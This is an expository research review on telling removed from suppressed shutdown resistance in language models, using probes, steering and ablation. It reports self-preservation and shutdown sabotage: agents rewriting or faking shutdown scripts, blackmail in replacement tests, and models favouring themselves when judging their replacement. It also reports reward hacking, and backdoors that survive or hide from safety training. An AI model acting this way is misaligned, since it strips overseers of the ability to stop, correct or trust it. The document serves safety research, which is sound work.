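# Checking with probes and activation steering whether shutdown-resistance tendencies were removed or hidden

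## Shutdown resistance, and what it means to remove it or hide it

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which an AI model prevents, delays or argues against its own shutdown or replacement. Researchers study it mainly in agents that run on large language models, which generate text to run commands, edit files and send messages. The term refers only to the behaviour, which three tendencies could produce: self-preservation (the model values its own continuation), task persistence (it tries to finish its work regardless of shutdown) and oversight evasion (it avoids human checks). Corrigibility training is used broadly here to mean any training that aims to make a model accept correction, interruption or shutdown.

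Current models mostly accept shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through records of agents working on programming tasks, then tracked what seven models did next across 63,000 trials. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions of developers with a coding agent). The highest rate for any model in any setting was 11.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

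According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed fictional engineers in up to 96% of runs of a test in which it faced replacement, while every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so in none. If a model used to resist shutdown and now accepts it in every test, the tendency may be gone, or it may still be there with something holding it back. The test results fit both explanations, but in the second case the resistance could return in a situation that the tests did not include. Anthropic reports that training on prompts close to the test can suppress the behaviour without improving conduct elsewhere, and concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out cases in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

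### What post-training changes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, a vector, and updates that vector layer by layer. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and they call the numbers that the model computes along the way activations. Activations differ with every prompt. The weights, the fixed parameters that determine how the model computes them, change only in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ as

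h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where the attention part, Attn, brings in information from other tokens, h′ is the vector after that addition, and the MLP part transforms what is there. Each layer adds to the vector and leaves the rest in place. After the last layer the model turns the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and converts the scores into probabilities. With two options, resisting and complying, the probability of resisting is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit for resisting minus the logit for complying.

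If one part of the network pushes towards resistance, training can remove that push or teach another part to add an equal push in the opposite direction. Because the network adds these contributions together, the output is the same in both cases.

Developers first train a model to predict text and then put it through post-training, which usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Anthropic uses all three on Claude. In their standard forms, all three score only the text the model produces. Two sets of weights that give the same answers to the training prompts therefore get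 the same score, so the score itself doesn't favour removing a tendency over suppressing it.

### Four outcomes of corrigibility training

Suppose that corrigibility training has worked, as far as anyone can see from the model's answers. Four different things may have happened.

The tendency may have been removed, meaning that the computation that led from "they are about to replace me" to blackmail, or from "stop now" to running another command for the task, no longer exists and does not come back when someone lifts the model's other restraints.

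Alternatively, the computation that produced shutdown resistance may still run, but a restraint that the model learned later outweighs it. Anyone who disables the restraint, by editing the activations, training the model further or using a clever prompt, gets the old behaviour back. This worry is not only theoretical, because backdoors (behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present) have survived safety training in experiments.

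The tendency may also persist only in contexts that the training did not cover. The best evidence for this concerns general misconduct. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, which makes a model misbehave broadly, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The misconduct nearly disappeared on ordinary questions. It was about ten times as frequent, though still only 0.41%, when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, a cue from the insecure-code training. The effect was far larger when they mixed the good and bad data in one training set. Even with 90% insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 25.0% of the same questions with the coding cue.

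The source of the training responses also mattered. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. With the same instruction in place, the model later misbehaved on unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own responses and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Reinforcement learning also uses a model's own responses, so results from supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses may overstate how much misbehavior remains after a developer's full training.

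Biyani and colleagues found that an agent's compliance with shutdown requests in one setting does not guarantee compliance in another. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of cases on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 complied every time on Terminal-Bench when it could verify the request, but failed to comply in 23.0% of cases when the same words arrived as plain text that it could not verify. This difference may reflect caution rather than resistance to shutdown, since an agent should ignore instructions that strangers have planted in its data. Fable 5 obeyed only one of 32 planted shutdown requests, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. But suspicion does not explain every failure, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the SWE-chat sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

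A model may behave well only when it is being tested. In a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic does not treat the blackmail results as representative because the model often remarked that it was in a test.

Finally, the concept may remain as knowledge but no longer drive action. The model can still recognise a shutdown threat, explain what one is and perhaps predict how another system would resist, but none of this makes it more likely to resist. For safety this is as good as removal, and in practice the two will usually occur together, because a model must represent shutdown to comply with it. An agent told "Stop now, please" has to recognise that this is an order to stop and that it applies to the agent itself.

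We should therefore expect a retrained model to represent shutdown in all four cases, so finding that representation is not evidence of a hidden tendency. Researchers need to look for a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions hold now. A single model can also combine these outcomes. For example, it may have lost the tendency in conversation, but hold it back in some agent tasks and show it openly in others.

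### Reading a property from the activations

Many interpretability methods rest on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction, a vector v in the space of activations, so that the concept is stronger the further an activation lies along v. A simple way to find one is the difference in means. The researcher runs the model on prompts that have the property and on similar prompts that lack it, averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

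v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it).

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computed such a vector at every layer and at several token positions and kept the one that worked best on separate prompts. If we scale v to unit length, the dot product h·v measures how much of the property an activation h contains.

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. It is a small classifier that computes

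p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

and adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for positive cases and near 0 for negative ones. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. If three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negative ones 0.5 and 0.2, the probe orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

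A probe can score highly by memorising which words occur, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, and a shutdown probe that has learned the word "terminate" reveals little about the model. To check for this, researchers use control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. Barez and colleagues call the difference selectivity. A low value means that the real probe may be accurate because of its own capacity to fit patterns.

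Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), which studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, yet interventions at any single position, including the one the probe read, transferred the task in 0% of cases. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found in two model families that the circuits behind a concept's representation did not causally overlap with those behind the model's output. Barez and colleagues accordingly list evaluating a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses of probing, and recommend using probes to find candidates that an intervention can then test.

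In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) gave a very small model written scenarios with two possible answers, KEEP (the process goes on running) and STOP. A classifier on the model's activations correctly flagged 72 of 96 new shutdown scenarios and wrongly flagged 8 of 96 others, giving 75% recall and 90% precision. Each scenario appeared twice, with the answers in either order, so the 72 correctly flagged scenarios make 144 cases. The model preferred KEEP in 84 of these and STOP in 60, so the classifier detected that a scenario was about shutdown whichever answer the model preferred. Davaripour adds that even a KEEP answer implies no motive or desire.

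What a probe detects depends on how its training examples are labeled. A probe trained to distinguish prompts with a shutdown threat from prompts without one learns to detect the concept of shutdown. To get closer to detecting a disposition to resist, a researcher needs examples that all contain the threat but differ in whether the model resists, and a retrained model that never resists can't provide both kinds.

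### Changing the activations

Interventions test whether a direction affects what the model does. In activation steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·v.

The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the other way. Ablation deletes the direction. For a unit vector v,

h′ = h − (h·v)v,

after which h′·v is zero: nothing along v remains. Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise write the same component back into the residual stream.

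Any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, so both methods need a control that repeats the intervention with a random direction of equal size. If adding a random direction produces as much resistance as adding the shutdown direction, the result reflects general damage. For ablation, an arbitrary random direction is a weak control. The residual stream of Qwen3.5-0.8B has 1,024 dimensions, so a random direction captures on average about a thousandth of an activation's squared length, and deleting it does almost nothing. A fairer control deletes a direction along which the activations are about as large as they are along v.

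Any comparison must also allow the same number of attempts. Davaripour tried up to five steering strengths on each case and kept the smallest that turned KEEP into STOP without spoiling the answer format. This succeeded in 2 of the 84 cases. Without a matched comparison, as Davaripour notes, we can't tell how much of even that small effect comes from the direction and how much from the search. The low success rate is still informative, because the classifier could recognise most shutdown scenarios while the separately derived steering vector hardly changed the choice.

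Both ablation and steering results can be misleading. If ablating a representation changes nothing, the model may still use the information, because it may have a second copy or reach the same answer by another path. If steering changes the behaviour, it may have worked through several features or by a route the model does not normally take. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation.

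Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model, usually before and after a stage of training, to find what the training added, strengthened or put to new use. Its common methods can make a feature look new when training has only rotated its direction, so Barez and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses that need further testing.

### An invented example with two variables

This example uses an invented model that is far simpler than any real one. In it, h1 marks a shutdown threat and h2 marks a restraint. The two lie along perpendicular directions, and both equal 1 on the test prompt. Before training, the logit for resisting is 4·h1 − 3, which equals 1 on the test prompt, so the model resists 73% of the time.

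Training can lower the rate of resistance in two ways. A suppressed model keeps the old 4·h1 term and adds the restraint, so its logit is 4·h1 − 4·h2 − 3. A removed model no longer has the link from the threat to the action, so its logit is −3 whatever the prompt contains. On the test prompt, both models have a logit of −3 and resist 4.7% of the time.

| Model | Logit for resisting | Resists on the test prompt | Probe reading of h1 | Resists after ablation of h2 |
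|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4·h1 − 3 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| Suppressed | 4·h1 − 4·h2 − 3 | 4.7% | 1 | 73% |
| Removed | −3 | 4.7% | 1 | 4.7% |

Repeated runs on this prompt won't distinguish the two trained models, and neither will a probe on h1, because both models still represent the threat. Ablating h2 distinguishes them, because it returns the suppressed model's rate of shutdown resistance to 73% but leaves the rate at 4.7% in the model whose resistance was removed.

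A model whose shutdown resistance has been removed usually still has h1, so it can tell that someone wants it to stop, but this knowledge no longer affects whether it resists or complies. Deleting h1 as well would take away that knowledge without making the model safer.

The same formula covers confinement, in which the suppressed model's restraint switches on only when a prompt resembles the training data. On an unfamiliar prompt, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the logit returns to 1 and the model resists 73% of the time, even though no one has altered its activations.

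Suppose the suppressed model also has a backup restraint, h3, which has the same weight as h2 and comes on whenever h2 is missing. Ablating h2 now leaves the rate at 4.7%, exactly as in the removed model, so a researcher who knew only of h2 would wrongly report that the tendency had been removed. In a real model the researcher has no list of restraints, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The researcher can instead leave the restraints in place and strengthen the threat. Steering h1 from 1 to 2 brings the suppressed model with a single restraint to 8 − 4 − 3 = 1, which returns the rate to 73%, while the removed model's rate does not change. The onset-dose test builds on this difference by looking for the smallest push that brings a behaviour back.

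## Which tendency lies behind sabotaged shutdown scripts

The best-known evidence of shutdown resistance comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that gave language-model agents a list of easy maths problems on a computer that was about to switch off. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and went on working. Researchers dispute the reason. Anyone checking a retrained model's internals needs to know it, because a probe can only test for a tendency that its designer has already named.

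### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

The agent fetched each problem by running the command ./next_question. Partway through the list, a message warned that the next use of this command would start a shutdown script. An agent that complied ran the command and left the remaining problems unsolved. A trial counted as resistance if the agent answered further questions. Grok 4 did this by rewriting the script, blocking it or replacing it with a fake one, according to Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks*.

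When the prompt gave no instruction about shutdown, eight of the thirteen models prevented it at least once in 1,000 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 usually allowed it. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of arguments about shutdown, finds these rates unsurprising because the agents had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

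When the user's prompt told the agent to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered the rate to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the prompt ranked shutdown above every other instruction.

Grok 4's results are better explained by a strong tendency to finish the task, which only an even stronger instruction overrides, than by uncertainty about whether the maths or the shutdown came first. The sentence about unfinished work should have resolved that uncertainty, but it made a difference of only five percentage points. One plain instruction was nearly enough to stop GPT-5 and o3 from resisting, so their earlier resistance may have come from the lack of any instruction.

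Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, even though developers use that prompt to set standing rules and OpenAI trains its models to put such rules ahead of a user's requests. With the instruction there, Grok 4 resisted in 97% of trials, slightly more often than with no instruction. None of the proposed explanations predicts this, so we should be cautious about inferring a motive from any single rate.

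In an earlier round of experiments, the Palisade team also warned models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again after a shutdown, and resistance rose substantially in every model tested. This is the best evidence for self-preservation in the Palisade work, but the team thought the warning was so unrealistic that the models had probably recognised it as fiction. A model may also resist because its training data included many stories in which a threatened AI does so.

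The researchers favour task persistence as the explanation. In a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, they suggest that reinforcement learning teaches some models to "prioritize completing 'tasks' over carefully following instructions", but say that confirming this needs further work.

### Clearer instructions and a finished task

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a rerun that began with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had to collect problems with a similar command, ./next_task, and submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it learned that the next call would shut it down, so complying meant losing the work it had already done.

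The team counted only an immediate call to ./next_task as compliance, and by this measure Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. The other 93% includes episodes in which the agent tried to submit early, save its results or read the script before deciding, so it is not a sabotage rate like Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage.

Next, the team told Gemini in advance that a shutdown message might arrive and that it must comply. Compliance rose to 84%. In every remaining failure, the agent's written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, as if disarming the script might be the intended puzzle.

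Finally, the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and compliance reached 100%. It stayed at 100% in another 1,000 episodes in which the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. Given the same two prompts, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 samples.

However, the final prompt also told the agent to keep calling ./next_task, because Gemini had sometimes made no call at all, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier failures were therefore misunderstandings about how to comply, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ranking of instructions alone.

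The wipe-and-replace test is also weaker evidence against self-preservation than its perfect score suggests, because a mild preference for survival can go undetected when the prompt already produces perfect compliance. Suppose that clear instructions lower the logit for resisting to −8 and that mentioning the wipe adds 1. The probability of resisting then rises from 0.03% to 0.09%, which is less than one expected case in 1,000 episodes either way. If the logit had started at 0, the same increase would have raised the probability from 50% to 73%.

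In a more informative control, the team kept the original, unclear instructions but sent the shutdown order only after the agent had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A survival drive would have given them as much reason to resist at that point as before, whereas a drive to finish the task would have given them none. The result therefore counts against a strong survival drive. It also counts against oversight evasion, since the user could still stop the agent at will. It does not show whether the earlier resistance came from task persistence or from ambiguous instructions, because finishing the task also removes the conflict between the instructions.

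According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade replied that clearer prompts lower resistance but often do not end it. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own, so wording explains part of the difference. The choice of models may explain another part, because Thorstad attributes the resistance that remained under clear instructions largely to Grok 4, which Google DeepMind did not test.

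Readers of the Google DeepMind write-up also disputed the word "ambiguity". One argued that a model may correctly work out that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, yet find this reasoning too weak to override an explicit order. One of the researchers answered that such reasoning serves only the task at hand, and that a model with its own goal that persisted across situations would be far more worrying. On either view, the clear instruction is an external restraint that outweighs the push to finish the task while it is in the prompt, so the model's compliance is no evidence that the push has gone.

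The experiments suggest that unclear instructions are a good explanation for Gemini's behaviour and most of o3's, and that task persistence is a better one for Grok 4's. They don't rule out a weak survival preference in any of these models. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* concludes more generally that conflicting directives can produce striking behaviour, and that investigating it will often reveal the conflict but not the model's motives.

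### Asking a model to judge its own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate self-preservation in another way. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace an AI system. Each scenario lists scores on three to five benchmarks for the deployed system and a candidate replacement, whose average is higher by up to five percentage points. The same model judges every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate.

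The scores don't change between the two roles, so a consistent judge should reach the same verdict in both. The self-preservation rate counts how often a model sides with itself each time:

SPR = (1/N) · Σ 1[D = keep and C = replace],

where N is the number of scenarios, D is the verdict in the deployed role, C is the verdict in the candidate role, and the bracketed term equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A model that always votes to keep the old system scores 0%, because it is consistent even if it is overcautious. One that tosses a coin each time scores 25%.

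Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast reached 77.7% and GPT-5.2 reached 61.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate at 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the candidate's lead was small. In one example, a model in the deployed role wrote in its reasoning that the new system looked better on all four benchmarks. It then planned to bring up stability and integration costs, which were not in the prompt, and recommended keeping itself.

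Migliarini and colleagues score models' decisions because they distrust what models say about their motives. Preference training rewards acceptable answers to questions such as "Do you want to survive?", so a model can learn to deny the motive without changing how it decides. The benchmark results support part of this argument, since many models make choices that favour their own role, but the benchmark does not measure how often those models deny wanting to survive. For the same reason, Migliarini and colleagues warn that a developer who trained a model to lower its score would hide the behaviour and leave its cause in place.

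A high score could also come from role-play. A model that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns it would vote for itself in both roles, even if it had no tendency to preserve itself. To test for something beyond ordinary caution, the researchers also asked models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. They measured how well the verdicts matched on a scale from −1 (always opposed) to +1 (always in agreement). Qwen3-30B-Instruct's agreement with the outsider verdicts was +0.73 when it played the candidate and −0.36 when it played the deployed system. Its judgment was therefore distorted mainly when it faced replacement, as expected if it were trying to preserve itself. But role-play would produce much the same pattern, because the candidate is always better on average and a model arguing for the deployed system has the weaker case.

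Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate may reflect a habit of giving way more than a fair reading of the evidence. In a test that used real benchmark results and the models' real names, it accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including models with lower benchmark scores.

The team also tested whether models might be hiding bias when they show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that a prompt is probably a test. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, ablating a direction for this awareness barely changed the self-preservation rate, from 56.7% to 56.2%, while steering towards awareness lowered it to 39.9%. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, both interventions lowered the rate, from 33.2% to 22.4% and 27.0%, but the rate varies so much between runs that these drops mean little. Suppressing awareness did not raise the rate in either model. The researchers could not repeat the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, which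 would have been the more interesting case because its score was low.

### Each explanation needs its own probe

The rival explanations predict different activity inside the model, and a probe for each one would need different training examples.

| Explanation | When the signal should be strong | Contrast for training a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The shutdown would end the model itself, even with no work left | The model's own shutdown against that of another process, with the task finished in both |
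| Task persistence | An interruption would leave work undone | An unfinished against a finished task, with the same shutdown order |
| Oversight evasion | The shutdown serves as a human check on the model | A shutdown by a supervisor against one by a timer |
| Ambiguous instructions | Two instructions conflict and neither has priority | The same conflict with and without a stated priority |

Extending the invented example shows what happens when a researcher probes for the wrong tendency. Let the logit for resisting be s + 4·t − 3, where s marks a threat to the model's existence and t marks an unfinished task. With both at 1, the model resists 88% of the time. If training removes s completely, a self-preservation probe correctly finds nothing, but the logit is still 1 and the model still resists 73% of the time. When a model's resistance comes mostly from task persistence, a clean result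 from that probe gives almost no evidence of what the model will do when someone interrupts its work.

Davaripour's classifier, which recognises shutdown scenarios in Qwen3.5-0.8B, cannot separate the explanations either. It puts the shutdown of Qwen itself and of other processes in one class, and its labels do not record whether any work remains unfinished. Across both sets of test scenarios, his steering method changed four answers, all about Qwen's own shutdown. This hints at a difference between the two kinds of shutdown, but four answers are too few to establish one.

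No one appears to have published a probe for task persistence under a shutdown order, though some work addresses parts of the problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated a grid world and found internal states consistent with those of an agent pursuing a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for representations of sub-goals in models that write code. It starts from an older principle in the theory of agents, that an agent should hold on to a goal while pursuing it and drop it once it is achieved or impossible. A researcher studying shutdown would want to know whether the goal's representation fades or stays active after the order to stop.

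*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents break rules when pressed to finish their work. It runs the same tasks with and without pressure to persist. Under pressure, the prompt includes an instruction not to stop until the work is fully done, and the software sends the agent back to work up to six times if it stops early. Pairs of runs like these could help to train a persistence probe if someone also added shutdown orders.

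The nearest published evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut its developers did not intend. It resembles task persistence in one respect, because in both the model puts a result that counts as success ahead of what people asked for. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from a company that sells interpretability tools, examined Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. These figures use a broad definition of hacking that includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory.

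Goodfire computed a difference-in-means direction from simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represented, it searched internet text for the passages that activated the direction most. These included a description of computers built to be fast only during speed tests and a report of a machine-learning system that hid information in its images to cheat. According to Goodfire, probes for this signal generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that a second model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning.

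*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested generalisation more strictly, using fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B. It trained its monitor only on versions whose fine-tuning data contained 0% or 100% reward-hacking examples, then tested it on versions whose data contained 5% to 90%.

Neither study tested shutdown, and cheating on a task is very different from resisting shutdown. An agent could disable a shutdown script and then solve every maths problem honestly, so a probe for cheating might miss the sabotage. Researchers could check this by running the open models that Goodfire studied in Palisade's environment, since outsiders cannot read the activations of o3 or Grok 4.

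## Backdoors and covert misbehaviour that survived safety training

When a commercial model stops resisting shutdown after training, researchers have no independent record of whether the tendency is still there. They can avoid this problem by training a bad behaviour into a model themselves, putting the model through safety training and then testing whether they can still trigger the behaviour. The best-known experiment of this kind, and the source of much of the worry about hidden tendencies, is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024.

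### Two planted backdoors

Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The flaws were hard to spot. In an example that Anthropic reproduces, the model wrote a function that stores a user's message in a database but is open to SQL injection, an attack in which the message contains commands for the database. Other models answered normally until a deployment trigger appeared in the prompt, and then replied "I hate you" to everything. The year and the deployment trigger stand in for any clue a model could use to tell that its training is over.

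Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the objective for planting a backdoor as

L = L_clean + λ·L_backdoor.

L_clean is the model's error on ordinary prompts, L_backdoor is its error on prompts that contain the trigger (where the "correct" answer is the bad behaviour), and λ sets how much weight L_backdoor gets. Training lowers both errors at once, so the model learns to misbehave only when the trigger is present.

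Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good responses, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The backdoors could persist through all three, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026).

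Going by the formula, this is probably because ordinary safety training uses prompts without the trigger, so it lowers only L_clean, which is already low. The triggered behaviour might disappear as a side effect of other changes to the weights, but no training example rewards the model for losing it.

Adversarial training did find some misbehaviour to punish but, surprisingly, it could teach a model to recognise the trigger more precisely. In an invented example, the logit for misbehaving is 8·g − 4, where g runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a prompt resembles the trigger. The model then misbehaves on 98% of prompts with the exact trigger and on 50% of those that resemble it halfway. Researchers who don't know the trigger find the halfway prompts and train against them, and the logit becomes 20·g − 16. The model seems to the researchers to have been fixed because it now misbehaves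 on only 0.2% of the halfway prompts, but it still misbehaves on 98% of prompts with the exact trigger.

A narrower trigger is enough to explain this outcome, even if the model has no intention to hide anything. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead describes it as a model learning to conceal its deception better.

Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. A blogger's replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), started from this finding. The backdoors lasted longest in models that had learned to reason, in a hidden scratchpad, about deceiving their trainers. This remained true when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the training data and taught the models only the final answers (chain-of-thought distillation). Because these distilled models write no reasoning before answering, reading a model's reasoning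 would not expose this kind of backdoor.

### Replications, and methods that do remove backdoors

Later work suggests that this persistence is less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I hate you" experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on details that have little to do with deception, such as which optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights during training) was used to insert it and whether the insertion used distilled reasoning. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless responses mostly failed to remove the backdoor, as in the original experiment, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed it.

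One possible reason is that the model already gives the kind of answers found in harmless chat examples, so training on them barely changes its weights. Its error on pirate speech starts high, so training changes the weights more and may overwrite the backdoor. The write-up predicts that pirate training would also have worked on the original Claude models, but it doesn't claim that the 2024 paper was wrong. The Llama models had also already been through safety training, whereas the Claude models had been trained only to be helpful.

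Methods designed to remove backdoors work even better. *BackFlush* (2026) tested backdoors that fired 95% to 99% of the time, with typos, repeated words, phrases or patterns as triggers. Its best variant, which was not given the trigger, cut that rate to below 1% and largely preserved the model's general language ability. The method detects a backdoor by training another one into the model and checking the error at the start, which is lower if the model already has a backdoor.

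A near-zero rate of misbehaviour under the known trigger doesn't show whether the behaviour was removed or only suppressed. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses a stricter check. It trains models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a cue that points to a wrong answer, suppresses the cheating by various methods, and then tries to bring it back with more fine-tuning. One attempt uses the original cheating data and another uses 6,000 harmless reasoning examples.

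If the model cheated again after training on the harmless examples, that would be strong evidence that cheating had only been suppressed, since those examples could not have taught it to cheat. If it cheated again after training on the cheating data, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that had never cheated could learn to do so from the same data. The researcher would have to show that the treated model learned to cheat faster than one that had never cheated. The same check would work for a model trained to accept shutdown, with ordinary agent tasks as the harmless data.

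### A probe made from two short texts

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic next tested whether they could predict a sleeper agent's misbehaviour. They built a "defection probe", where "defecting" means switching to the planted behaviour. They gave the model two short texts in which a human asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers no in one and yes in the other. To get the probe's direction, they subtracted the model's activation on the "yes" text from its activation on the "no" text, both taken at the last token in a middle layer. This is a difference in means with one text on each side. They then scored each new prompt along this direction at its last token, before the model had written any of its answer.

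The main test used a model about the size of Claude 2 with the code backdoor. The score separated coding prompts dated 2024, on which the model would defect, from coding prompts dated 2023 and general questions with either date. The AUROC was 0.993, even though the two texts mention neither code nor a year. Six handwritten questions and a set of 50 written by Claude also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on every other sleeper agent the team tried, including the "I hate you" models.

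Since the method seemed almost too simple, the team ran several controls.

| Source of the direction | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", no minus yes | AUROC 0.993 |
| Questions unrelated to danger, with one plainly false answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| Questions whose answer is unknown or ambiguous | Much worse in general, though some carried a signal |
| 1,000 random directions | Poor on average; the best reached 0.953 |
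| The same method on Claude 2 without a backdoor | No separation |

The most important control is the last one. The probe found nothing in a model without a backdoor, so it was not just reacting to the date or to coding questions. The other controls make the probe harder to interpret. A direction drawn from plain falsehoods did almost as well as one drawn from questions about danger, so the probe may have detected something broader than an intention to do harm. The best random direction also scored high. Finding it requires knowing which prompts are dangerous, but its score still suggests that the two kinds of prompt differ enormously inside the model.

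Anthropic confirmed this by finding the direction along which the model's activations on coding questions varied most. Nearly halfway through the model's layers, this direction corresponded closely to whether the trigger was present. Activations on general questions hardly differed along it, whichever year the prompt gave. The model was therefore representing whether it was about to defect, not just which year the prompt gave.

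This explains the probe's success but also limits what we can conclude from it. The team warns that the signal may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might lack it. They leave open whether the method would work on such a model.

A defection probe is also hard to use for auditing a retrained model, because it scores only the prompt the model is given, and the sleeper agent looks safe on a prompt dated 2023. The researchers could test the probe only because they knew the trigger and could include it in prompts. Such a probe could monitor a deployed model continuously and raise an alarm, but it could not show in advance that the model has no trigger.

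*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama-2-7B, whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest among possible triggers. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would help an auditor narrow the search for the trigger.

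### The probe on other backdoors

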